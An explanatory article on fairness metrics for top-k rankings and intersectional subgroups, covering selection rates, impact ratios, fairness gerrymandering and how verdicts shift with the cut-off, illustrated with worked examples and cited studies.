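# Fairness metrics for top-k rankings and intersectional subgroups

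## What do demographic parity and equal opportunity measure when a ranking is cut at k?

Employers, universities and public agencies often rank people and select the first k. Fairness metrics for top-k rankings compare how groups fare in that selection. Groups are defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex on which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern. A single-attribute group shares one of these, as women do, while an intersectional group shares a combination, as Black women do.

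Demographic parity compares how often members of each group get selected. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who ought to be selected. Researchers first developed both metrics for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, and cutting a ranking at k changes how they work.

### Rankings and cut-offs

A ranker puts a set of candidates in order. The simplest kind computes a score for each candidate from a formula and sorts by it. Other rankers use a model trained on past examples to predict the order. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) illustrates the simplest kind with eight college applicants. An admissions officer adds up each applicant's high school grades, verbal test result and mathematics test result, each scored from 1 to 5. The totals are 14, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and the officer interviews the top four.

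The pool has four men and four women, but the top four has three men and one woman. If the officer wants the interviews to match the pool's gender balance, the smallest change is to swap the fourth applicant, a white man with 10 points, and the fifth, an Asian woman with 8. The two Black applicants, in sixth and seventh place, don't get an interview either way.

The swap also shows that in a ranking, unlike in classification, one candidate's outcome depends on everyone else's, as Zehlike and colleagues stress. With k fixed, each person who moves into the top k pushes someone else out. A classifier labels each person independently, so a bank could in principle approve every loan applicant.

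The cut-off matters because the person at position k usually gets a benefit that the person at k + 1 does not, however close their scores. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of job interviews and disaster response, where decision-makers act on the top of the list and the order further down makes little difference. Medical triage can work the same way. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) describes a ranking of patients by their use of health care, in which those at the top are first in line for extra help.

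Order inside the top k can matter too. If the officer interviews in ranked order and may stop early, first place is worth more than fourth, so some metrics give more weight to higher positions. Zhang and colleagues propose one such metric and remark that there is no widely accepted definition of top-k fairness. Demographic parity and equal opportunity at k are simpler because they treat the top k as a set and ignore the order within it.

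### Intersectional groups

The idea of an intersectional group comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised what she called the single-axis framework of US antidiscrimination law, in which courts considered race or sex, one at a time. She argued that this framework defined race discrimination by the experience of Black men and sex discrimination by the experience of white women. The law then protected a Black woman only as far as her experience matched one or the other.

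One of Crenshaw's main examples is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the layoff policy at a car plant in St. Louis. The company laid off the most recently hired workers first, which amounts to ranking the workforce by seniority and cutting the list. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. By late 1973 it employed 155, of whom it had hired 137 that year. The layoffs of January 1974 cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, so about three in four workers kept their jobs, but the janitor was the only Black woman who did. The trial court nevertheless held that the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because the company had hired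 women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. It wanted to combine the race claim with another lawsuit, and dismissed it when the judge in that case refused.

The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, though it upheld part of the result on other grounds, and Crenshaw acknowledges that some later courts recognised Black women as a protected group. Even with recognition, she finds a practical difficulty in a second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. The court would not let the plaintiff, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her claim with statistics on Black women alone. Promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have closed the gap she complained of, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such a small shortfall.

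### Counting who gets selected

To illustrate the formulas, suppose 200 people apply for a job: 80 white men, 60 white women, 40 Black men and 20 Black women. The employer ranks them by score and interviews the first 20, so k = 20. Those 20 are 9 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 1 Black woman.

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who are in the top k:

selection rate = (group members in the top k) ÷ (group members in the pool)

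For Black women this is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. For white men it is 9 ÷ 80, or 11.25%. Across the whole pool it is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%.

Demographic parity at k requires every group to have the same selection rate at cut-off k. That rate must be k divided by the size of the pool, because the group rates, weighted by group size, average to that figure. Parity in this pool would therefore mean selecting 10% of each group: 8 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 2 Black women. The selection above is off by one person in each of two groups. The condition depends only on head counts, not on anyone's qualifications.

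A second way to express the same comparison is the representation ratio, which sets a group's share of the top k against its share of the pool:

representation ratio = (group's share of the top k) ÷ (group's share of the pool)

Black women are 5% of the top 20 and 10% of the pool, so their representation ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation. The ratio also equals the group's selection rate divided by the whole pool's selection rate, which here is also 5% ÷ 10%, so demographic parity holds exactly when every group's ratio is 1.

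Papers use these terms inconsistently. Yang and colleagues use "selection rate" for the representation ratio and describe a group with a selection rate of 1.5. The selection rate proper is a share of a group's members and cannot exceed 1, so a higher value is a sign that the term refers to the ratio. *A Tutorial on Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Piccirillo, 2025) lists the selection rate proper as "group fairness".

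Employment law prefers a third number, the impact ratio, which takes the most selected group as its yardstick:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected group)

White men have the highest rate here, so the impact ratio for Black women is 5% ÷ 11.25%, or 0.44.

| Group | In the pool | In the top 20 | Selection rate | Representation ratio | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
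| White men | 80 | 9 | 11.25% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| White women | 60 | 6 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Black men | 40 | 4 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Black women | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.44 |

White women and Black men each get their proportional share of the interviews, but their impact ratios are below 1 because the impact ratio compares them with white men, the most selected group, rather than with the whole pool. A group's impact ratio can never be higher than its representation ratio, because the most selected group's selection rate is always at least as high as the pool's average.

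Under the four-fifths rule used in the US, an impact ratio below 0.8 signals possible adverse impact, the legal term for a procedure that looks neutral but works against a group. The rule is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Of the four intersectional groups in the example, only Black women have a ratio below 0.8. The disparities look smaller when groups are defined by a single attribute. Women as a whole have a selection rate of 7 ÷ 80 against 13 ÷ 120 for men, an impact ratio of 0.81, which passes. Black applicants have a rate of 5 ÷ 60 against 15 ÷ 140 for white applicants, a ratio of 0.78, which narrowly fails.

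The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, plans to rescind. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The ratio is also used outside the guidelines, for instance in the bias audits that New York City requires of automated hiring tools.

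### Counting who gets missed

Equal opportunity also requires a standard for who deserved selection. In a ranking, that standard is a second list called the ground-truth ranking, the order an auditor takes as correct. For job applicants, it might come from an expert panel, or from performance ratings if the employer had hired everyone. Yang and colleagues treat the people in the top k of the ground-truth ranking as truly qualified, and count how many of them the ranking under test also places in its top k.

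Each person then falls into one of four classes. True positives are in the top k of both lists. False negatives are in the top k of the ground truth, but the ranking under test leaves them out. False positives are in the tested top k without being in the true one, and true negatives are in neither. Sensitivity is the share of a group's truly qualified members who are selected:

sensitivity = (true positives) ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

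Equal opportunity at k means that every group has the same sensitivity at cut-off k, which Criscuolo and colleagues call recall.

Suppose that the ground-truth top 20 for the invented pool contains 8 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 2 Black women. Every group then has the same base rate at k, the share of its members who count as truly qualified:

base rate at k = (true positives + false negatives) ÷ (group members in the pool)

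It is 10% for every group, for example 2 ÷ 20 for Black women. Suppose also that the employer's selection overlaps with the ground truth as follows.

| Group | Truly qualified | Qualified and selected | Qualified but missed | Selected but not qualified | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| White women | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Black men | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
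| Black women | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The selection fails both demographic parity and equal opportunity. A qualified white man had a 75% chance of an interview and a qualified Black woman 50%, although there were only two qualified Black women. The two metrics can differ even in this small example. White women hold exactly their proportional share of the places, 6 out of 20, but two of those places went to women outside the true top 20 while two qualified white women missed out. Demographic parity counts only how many places each group receives, so it does not reflect whether the people selected were qualified.

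The employer in the table missed six qualified people and interviewed six others in their place. These two numbers are always equal when both lists stop at k, because the lists contain the same number of names. An employer cannot raise sensitivity for every group by selecting more people, as a bank could by approving more loans, unless it raises k.

In a top-k metric, "qualified" means being among the best k in the ground-truth ranking, so raising k changes who counts as qualified. The person ranked 21st is unqualified when k is 20 and qualified when k is 25. In lending, by contrast, whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on how many other loans the bank makes. An employer with 20 interview slots may have 50 applicants who could do the job, but only 20 of them would count as qualified when k is 20.

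Equal opportunity also depends on where the ground truth comes from. If an auditor takes the employer's own scores as the correct order, the employer's top k and the correct top k are identical, and every group with anyone in the top k has a sensitivity of 100%. A separate source helps only if it is sound. If the ground truth comes from managers' ratings and the managers underrated Black women, the women they pushed below the cut-off do not count as qualified, so leaving them out of the interviews does not lower the group's sensitivity.

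## How can a ranking be proportional by race and by sex and still leave out Black women?

An employer can give each race and each sex its proportional share of the interviews without interviewing any Black women. Totals by race and by sex are sums over intersectional groups, and different counts for those groups can add up to the same totals.

In the same pool of 200 applicants for 20 interviews, 120 applicants are men and 140 are white. If the interviews are proportional by sex and by race, they go to 12 men and 8 women, and to 14 white and 6 Black applicants.

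Let x be the number of Black women among the 20. The other 6 − x Black interviewees are men, and the other 8 − x women are white. White men fill the rest of the men's 12 places, which makes 12 − (6 − x), or 6 + x. The totals do not determine x, which can be any whole number from 0 to 6.

| Group | In the pool | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 7 (8.75%) | 8 (10%) | 12 (15%) |
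| White women | 60 | 8 (13.3%) | 7 (11.7%) | 6 (10%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Black men | 40 | 6 (15%) | 5 (12.5%) | 4 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Black women | 20 | 0 (0%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) |

Every column satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. When x is 0, the employer interviews 12 of 120 men, 8 of 80 women, 14 of 140 white applicants and 6 of 60 Black applicants, or 10% of each group. An audit that examined race and sex separately would report impact ratios of 1.00, even though the employer interviews no Black women. In a group of 20, that could be chance. All four intersectional groups have the same selection rate only when x is 2. When x is 6, the employer leaves out Black men instead.

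Moving from x = 2 to x = 0 takes two places each from Black women and white men, and gives two each to white women and Black men. This lowers the selection rate of Black women by 10 percentage points and that of white men by only 2.5, because the pool has four times as many white men as Black women. Even so, white men end up with half the selection rate of Black men, so an intersectional audit under the four-fifths rule would flag white men too.

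An employer can produce this result while trying to fix a disparity. The selection in the previous section had 9 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 1 Black woman, which left women and Black applicants each one place short of proportional. Replacing one white man with a Black woman would correct both shortfalls and give every intersectional group an interview rate of 10%. Replacing two white men with a white woman and a Black man would also correct both, but would leave Black women with one interview. If the employer checks only the totals by race and by sex, the choice between the two may depend on which candidates rank just below the cut-off.

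### How much the totals leave open

With more races, the totals by race and sex leave more subgroup counts undetermined. Criscuolo and colleagues describe a top six with three women and three men, and with two Hispanic, two white and two Black candidates. Both Hispanic candidates are women and both Black candidates are men, so the selection has no Hispanic men and no Black women. In general, the totals for r races and s sexes leave (r − 1)(s − 1) counts undetermined. With two sexes, that is one count for two races and two counts for three. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersectional groups, but the attribute totals and k give only 11 independent equations, so 1,013 counts remain undetermined.

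Proportional totals guarantee Black women places in the top k only when women's share of the pool and Black applicants' share add up to more than 100%. In the example, men have 12 places, so all six places for Black applicants can go to men. If the pool were instead 60% women and 60% Black, 12 of the 20 places would go to Black applicants and only 8 to men, so at least four Black women would get interviews. Where women and Black applicants are both minorities, as in many applicant pools, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

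### Why the implication runs one way

Equal rates across intersectional groups guarantee equal rates by race and by sex. The proof is short, because a single-attribute group's selection rate is a weighted average of the rates of the intersectional groups inside it. The weights are each group's share of the members. For women in the example pool:

women's rate = (60 ÷ 80) × white women's rate + (20 ÷ 80) × Black women's rate

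If both rates on the right equal 10%, the average is 10% whatever the weights. The same holds for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so parity across the four intersectional groups implies parity by sex and by race. Parity by sex and by race doesn't imply parity across the four groups, because many pairs of rates have the same average. At x = 0, the average for women is also 10%: 0.75 × 13.3% + 0.25 × 0%.

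The rate for a race or sex is an average of the rates for its intersectional groups, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of those rates or higher than the highest. If all the intersectional groups pass the four-fifths rule, every race and each sex therefore passes it too, even when the groups' rates are only roughly equal.

Equal opportunity works the same way, but sensitivity counts only truly qualified people, so each group is weighted by its number of qualified members rather than its total size. In the earlier ground truth, 8 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 2 Black women were qualified. Suppose the employer selects 3, 4, 3 and 0 of them, respectively. Sensitivity is then 50% for men (6 of 12), women (4 of 8), white applicants (7 of 14) and Black applicants (3 of 6), but zero for Black women. Selecting 4, 3, 2 and 1 would make sensitivity 50% for all four intersectional groups.

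In that ground truth, Black women happen to be a quarter of both the qualified women and all the women in the pool. If only one of the eight qualified women were Black, leaving her out would lower women's sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points rather than 25. The fewer members of a group are qualified in the ground truth, the less the group's exclusion affects the single-attribute figures.

### Fairness gerrymandering

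Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party, though they use the term whether or not the result is intended. In their example, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves every Black man and every white woman but no one else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. If the same share of each of the four groups is qualified, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex, while rejecting every qualified Black woman.

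The example is extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues trained classifiers with fairness imposed on each protected attribute separately. The classifiers still had substantial subgroup unfairness. Imposing fairness on the subgroups themselves made the classifiers much fairer, with a mild loss of accuracy. These experiments are evidence that the pattern arises without anyone designing it, but they give little indication of how often it arises in top-k selection, because classifiers have no fixed number of places to fill.

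The remedy of Kearns and colleagues is to require approximate fairness across a large, predefined family of subgroups. They do not require it for every conceivable set of people, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They also weight each subgroup's disparity by its size. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, give the measure for demographic parity, which in the terms used here is:

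weighted disparity = (group's share of the pool) × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate|

The weighting makes the measure easier to estimate, since small groups supply little data, but it also makes their exclusion look minor. When x is 0, Black women have a weighted disparity of 0.10 × 10%, or 0.01. White men, whose rate is 7.5%, have 0.40 × 2.5%, which is also 0.01. The values match because each group is two places short of its proportional share, even though white men get three quarters of their share and Black women get no interviews. An auditor who tolerated disparities of up to 0.02 would pass both groups.

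### What single-attribute figures can establish

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object to size-weighting because it permits very high unfairness towards tiny groups. They judge a classifier by the ratio between its highest and lowest rates across intersectional groups, regardless of group size, and ask how well an auditor can estimate that ratio from single-attribute data.

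They prove an exact answer under two conditions. Race and sex must be independent in the pool, meaning that the share of women is the same in every race, and they must also be independent among the people selected. Black women's share of the pool is then the Black share times the women's share, and the same is true in the top k. Dividing one by the other gives:

Black women's representation ratio = Black applicants' ratio × women's ratio

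The worst intersectional impact ratio is likewise the worst ratio for race multiplied by the worst ratio for sex. If race and sex each show exact parity, so do their intersections, but small disparities compound. If the impact ratios for women and for Black applicants are both 0.85, each group passes the four-fifths rule, but Black women have a ratio of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and fail.

Molina and Loiseau call these conditions too strong to expect in practice, and they give a counterexample to show that independence in the pool is not enough. In their example, two yes-or-no attributes are independent in the pool, and each value of each attribute has a selection rate of one half. But two of the four intersectional groups have a rate of three quarters, and the other two have a rate of one quarter. The second condition fails because the selected people come disproportionately from the first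 two groups.

The independence assumption also fails in the x = 0 selection. Race and sex are close to independent in the pool, which has 20 Black women where exact independence would require 24. Among the 20 people selected, independence would require 2.4 Black women, but there are none. An auditor can discover this only by counting the Black women in the top 20. With just two attributes, that count gives the intersectional selection rate directly, so the formula is unnecessary. The formula is more useful with many attributes, when some intersectional groups have too few members to measure.

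For cases without independence, Molina and Loiseau prove a weaker bound. They work with logarithms, so that ratios for different attributes add instead of multiplying. Draw an outcome at random, then draw two people who received it, and compare how often their groups receive that outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is at most:

(sum of the largest single-attribute log ratios) + 2√2 × s* ÷ √δ

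Here s* measures the departure from independence and is zero when both conditions hold. The auditor chooses δ, the share of comparisons that the bound may fail to cover. Two features limit its use in a hiring audit:

- **It is loose.** With δ at 10%, the multiplier on s* is about 8.9. An s* of only 0.1 would therefore allow intersectional rates to differ by a further factor of 2.4, far more than the four-fifths rule tolerates.
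- **It can omit small groups.** A group with 3% of the people receiving each outcome appears in about 6% of random pairs. A bound that covers 90% of pairs can hold however badly that group fares.

Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 1990 US census data with almost 2.5 million records, using sets of eight protected attributes and a classifier that predicted poverty. The bounds were loose there too, and Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that they are not very effective. Adding up the single-attribute log ratios came reasonably close to the true intersectional figure on average. That shortcut fails on their synthetic data, which has ten attributes and random rates. Each single-attribute rate averages over 512 intersectional groups, whose differences mostly cancel out, so the sum is close to zero even though the groups' rates differ widely. The shortcut is more accurate when an auditor has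 enough data to treat some attributes, such as race and sex, as one.

### When a subgroup's gap looks like the whole group's

Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a large gap in one intersectional group makes its whole race or sex look disadvantaged. Pastor and Bonchi (2024), in *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, give an example from 21,791 US law students ranked by their scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They compare each group's average score with the average for all students. The weighted-average argument applies to these score gaps just as it does to gaps in selection rates.

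| Group | Share of students | Average score against all students | Share of top 300 | Share of top 300 after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 44% | −0.487 | 36% | 51% |
| White women | 35% | +0.479 | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| African-American women | 4% | −7.701 | 0% | 11% |
| White men | 49% | +0.96 | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| African-American men | 2% | −6.773 | 0% | 7.7% |

Women as a whole score below average, but white women, who make up about four fifths of them, score above it. African-American women, roughly one woman in eleven, score so far below average that without them the remaining women would be slightly above it. Pastor and Bonchi point out that raising every woman's score would help white women, who are not behind, and push African-American men further down the ranking.

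White women still score about half a point lower than white men. They beat the overall average partly because it includes groups with much lower scores, and they have slightly less than their proportional share of the top 300. But in these data, most of the gap for all women does not come from white women's scores, so a remedy aimed at women in general would mostly go to women who are not the main source of the gap.

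Pastor and Bonchi's remedy, Div-Rank, adjusts the scores of intersectional groups directly. It finds the group with the largest statistically significant shortfall in average score, adds the same number of points to each member's score, and subtracts a smaller amount from everyone else's so that the overall average stays the same. It then repeats the process with the next group. The first round raised African-American women's scores by 7.7 points and lowered everyone else's by about 0.3. This shrank the gap for all women from −0.49 to −0.11, which was no longer statistically significant, without any adjustment for women in general. African-American men, whose scores fell in that round, needed their own correction later.

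The re-ranking reduced the number of significantly disadvantaged groups from 11 to zero. The new order stayed close to the old one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 (1 means identical rankings), but the top of the list changed much more. Before the re-ranking, the first African-American woman was in position 777. Afterwards, African-American women held 11% of the top 300, nearly three times their 4% share of students, and white men's share fell to well below their 49% share of students. Equalising average scores does not equalise selection rates at a cut-off, because those rates also depend on how widely each group's scores spread around its average.

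Adjusting scores for a broad category can leave a group within it at a disadvantage, as Pastor and Bonchi found in a comparison on race alone. They applied an older method that matches a protected group's scores to everyone else's, and treated all non-white students as one protected group. Four of the five disadvantaged racial groups no longer had a significant shortfall, but African-American students still had one of about 2.5 points. The number of groups significantly above average rose from one to three.

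### Does correcting race and sex separately correct the intersection?

Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022) tested this for rankings in *MANI-Rank*. They consider a committee whose members each rank the candidates and then need a single consensus ranking that disagrees with theirs as little as possible. MANI-Rank also limits how unfair the consensus ranking can be for each protected attribute and for their intersection.

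One way to measure unfairness is to compare each member of a group with each candidate outside it. The group's score is the share of these pairs in which the member ranks higher. A group entirely at the top scores 1, a group entirely at the bottom scores 0, and 0.5 counts as proportional treatment. The gap for an attribute, such as race, is the largest difference between the scores of any two of its groups. The intersectional gap is calculated the same way for intersectional groups, such as Black women.

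The main test used synthetic data, with 90 candidates spread evenly over five races and three genders, so that each of the 15 intersectional groups had six members. Cachel and colleagues generated 150 rankings at a time by random variation around a central ranking. In the least fair central ranking, the gaps were 0.70 for gender, 0.70 for race and 1.00 for the intersection, which means that one intersectional group was at the very top and another at the very bottom. In the fairest they were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.54. The researchers then computed consensus rankings with a maximum permitted gap of 0.1, applied in different ways:

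| Gaps limited to 0.1 | Gender and race gaps | Intersectional gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Well above 0.1 | Well above 0.1 |
| Gender and race | Both within 0.1 | Well above 0.1 |
| Intersection only | Gender still above 0.1 | Within 0.1 |
| Gender, race and intersection | Both within 0.1 | Within 0.1 |

Fairness limits on gender and race still left a large intersectional gap, whatever the starting level of fairness and however much the rankings agreed. The free-count argument predicts this, because limits on two attributes leave plenty of room for some of the 15 intersectional groups to do badly.

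The third row seems to contradict the proof that fairness across intersections guarantees fairness by race and by sex because it uses a different measure. The selection rate for women is an average of the rates for the groups of women, but the pairwise score for women is not an average of those groups' scores. Pairs of women of different races count towards the intersectional scores but not towards the score for women as a whole. With the group sizes in this experiment, a gender's distance from 0.5 is 1.4 times the average distance of its five intersectional groups, so an intersectional gap of 0.1 can coexist with a gender gap of up to 0.14. For race the factor is about 1.17. The guarantee still holds for perfect parity, since each gender and race would score exactly 0.5 if every intersectional group did. It can fail only when the auditor allows some tolerance, as any practical audit must.

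Cachel and colleagues also applied the full method to a dataset of exam scores for 200 students, with three rankings based on mathematics, reading and writing. The protected attributes were gender, race and whether a student received subsidised lunches. An ordinary consensus ranking had gaps of 0.14 for gender, 0.30 for race and 0.34 for lunch subsidies, and an intersectional gap of 0.52. With all gaps limited to 0.05, the method reduced them to 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. A stricter limit makes the consensus depart further from the rankings it combines.

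A perfect pairwise score does not guarantee a group any places in the top k, because the score covers the entire ranking. Suppose the 20 Black women in the pool of 200 held positions 91 to 110. Each would rank above 90 of the 180 applicants outside the group and below the other 90, so their score would be a perfect 0.5, but none of them would get one of the 20 interviews.

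## Why does the verdict on a group change with the cut-off?

A ranking can represent a group proportionally at one cut-off and under-represent it at another. A group's selection rate is the share of its members above the cut-off, and this share falls faster for some groups than for others as the cut-off becomes stricter. The examples below assume groups so large that chance has no effect.

### From k to a score threshold

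Selecting the first k people from a pool of N amounts to selecting everyone who scores above some threshold t. Call the share of a group above that threshold S(t). The threshold is the score at which the groups' shares, weighted by group size, add up to the share of the pool selected:

k ÷ N = w₁ × S₁(t) + w₂ × S₂(t) + …

Each w is a group's share of the pool, and each S(t) is that group's selection rate. Raising k lowers t, so every group's rate rises, but not necessarily by the same factor.

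With normally distributed scores, the rates have a simple form. Measure scores in standard deviations of a reference group with an average of 0. If another group's average is m lower and its standard deviation is s, then:

reference group's rate = 1 − Φ(t)

other group's rate = 1 − Φ((t + m) ÷ s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table fixes the reference group's selection rate at 50%, 10% or 1%, which puts the threshold at 0, 1.28 or 2.33. The table gives the other group's selection rate, with its ratio to the reference group's rate in brackets. When that ratio is below 1, it is the impact ratio from the earlier sections.

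| Other group's scores | Reference rate 50% | Reference rate 10% | Reference rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0.3 lower, same spread | 38.2% (0.76) | 5.7% (0.57) | 0.43% (0.43) |
| Average 0.2 lower, standard deviation 1.2 | 43.4% (0.87) | 10.8% (1.08) | 1.76% (1.76) |
| Average 0.6 lower, same spread | 27.4% (0.55) | 3.0% (0.30) | 0.17% (0.17) |

### A lower average

In the first row, the gap between the averages is the same at every cut-off, but the ratio falls from 0.76 to 0.43 as selection tightens. Someone in the lower-scoring group must score at least 0.3 standard deviations above the group's average to pass the first threshold, and 2.63 above it to pass the last. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks proportionally faster further from the average, so the same shift removes a larger proportion of the people who remain.

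A longer list helps the lower-scoring group because that group is better represented just below the cut-off than among those already selected. At the 10% threshold, its selection rate is 57% of the reference group's. Relative to group size, it has 65% as many people near the threshold as the reference group, so extending the list raises the ratio of selection rates.

Personnel psychologists have long known this pattern. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate impact ratios for a range of score gaps and selection rates. For a gap of 0.3, the ratios are 0.76, 0.57 and 0.40 at the three cut-offs used here. The last figure differs from 0.43 because they divide rates rounded to three decimals. For a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 0.62 when the employer selects half the reference group and 0.38 when it selects a tenth. Under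 the four-fifths rule, a gap of 0.3 passes only if the employer selects at least about 60% of the reference group.

The verdict also depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates by ratio or by difference. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, as a difference between selection rates. In the first row, that difference shrinks from 11.8 percentage points to 4.3 and then to 0.6, while the ratio gets worse at each step. An auditor who allows a difference of up to 5 points would fail the ranking at the loosest cut-off and pass it at the other two.

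### A different spread

In the second row, the other group has a slightly lower average but a wider spread. It is under-represented when the employer selects half the reference group, and over-represented when it selects a tenth. The rates are equal where (t + m) ÷ s = t, which gives:

t = m ÷ (s − 1)

With m = 0.2 and s = 1.2, the threshold is 1, and about 16% of the reference group scores above it. The wider-spread group passes the four-fifths rule at every cut-off because its ratio never falls below about 0.86, but the reference group fails the rule when the employer selects less than about 5% of the reference group.

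The spread of scores can differ between groups because true quality varies more in one group, or because the assessor judges one group less precisely. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) study the second possibility in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. In their model, the employer sees each candidate's true quality plus random noise, which is larger for one group. An employer who takes the highest estimates under-represents the low-noise group when selecting few people and the high-noise group when selecting many. If the groups differ only in noise, the switch happens when the employer selects half the pool.

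An employer that knows how noisy its estimates are gets the opposite result. It discounts high estimates more when they are less reliable, which pulls the high-noise group's scores closer to the average. Suppose true quality has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. A cut-off on raw estimates that selects 10% of the low-noise group selects 15.5% of the high-noise group. If the employer corrects for noise, a cut-off that selects 10% of the low-noise group selects only 5.3% of the high-noise group.

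As with Div-Rank, equalising averages does not equalise selection rates when spreads differ. The university course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* warns of this for bonus points given to a lower-scoring group with a smaller spread. For example, suppose a group has an average 0.3 below the reference group's and a standard deviation of 0.8, and each member gets 0.3 extra points. The group's selection rate then equals the reference group's at the 50% cut-off, but is 0.55 times that group's rate at 10% and 0.18 times at 1%.

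Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how well average score gaps between groups predict who gets selected. They had ten open-weight language models score résumés with names signalling eight combinations of race and sex, then simulated choosing the best from pools of eight. The correlation between the average score gap and the gap in selection rates was only 0.13, not distinguishable from zero. On an essay-grading task it was 0.89. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the correlations differed because the résumé scores were skewed and had more extreme outliers.

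A measure based on pairwise comparisons did much better on the résumés, with a correlation of 0.86, but choosing one or two people out of eight is far less selective than choosing one in a hundred.

The normal curve is an assumption, and it matters most at strict cut-offs. If scores had an exponential upper tail instead, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would give a ratio of 0.74 at every high threshold. With a tail heavier than exponential, the ratio would move towards 1 as the cut-off became stricter. An auditor who has the ranking can avoid the assumption by calculating selection rates at each cut-off.

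### Two penalties

The third row combines two disadvantages. Suppose white women and Black men each score 0.3 lower on average than white men, and Black women score 0.6 lower because both penalties apply to them. When the employer selects 10% of white men, the ratio is 0.57 for white women and Black men and 0.30 for Black women. When it selects 1%, the ratios fall to 0.43 and 0.17.

The two single penalties add up only on the score scale, so whether Black women's disadvantage is more or less than their sum depends on the scale used. Multiplying the ratios for the single penalties predicts ratios of 0.32 and 0.19 for Black women, which are slightly too high because the second penalty acts further out in the tail than the first. In percentage points, the combined loss is smaller than the sum. At the 10% cut-off, each penalty alone lowers the selection rate by 4.3 points, but together they lower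 it by 7.0 points rather than 8.6.

Yang and colleagues' model of the score includes one term for sex, one for race and one for the combination, because research on intersectionality reports combined disadvantages greater than the sum of the separate ones. If the combination lowered Black women's scores by another 0.1, their ratio at the 10% cut-off would fall from 0.30 to 0.24. But a low ratio alone is not evidence of such an effect, since the separate penalties for sex and race already produce 0.30.

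Penalties can also build up across tests. For two equally weighted tests with score gaps d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of r, Sackett and colleagues give the gap in the combined score as:

d = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

Combining two uncorrelated tests that each have a gap of 0.3 increases the gap to 0.42, because averaging reduces individual variation but not the group difference. At the 10% cut-off, this lowers the ratio from 0.57 to 0.44. Combining a test that has a gap of 1.0 with an uncorrelated test that has no gap reduces the gap only to 0.71, not to the 0.5 that many people expect.

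### Measures that sum over cut-offs

Some researchers avoid relying on a single k by combining many. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed normalised discounted KL-divergence, or rKL. KL-divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. At each cut-off i, rKL compares the groups' shares of the top i with their shares of the pool:

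D(i) = sum over groups of (share of top i) × log(share of top i ÷ share of pool)

The ratio inside the logarithm is the representation ratio, so D(i) is zero when every group has exactly its proportional share. The measure then adds up the results for the top 10, top 20 and so on:

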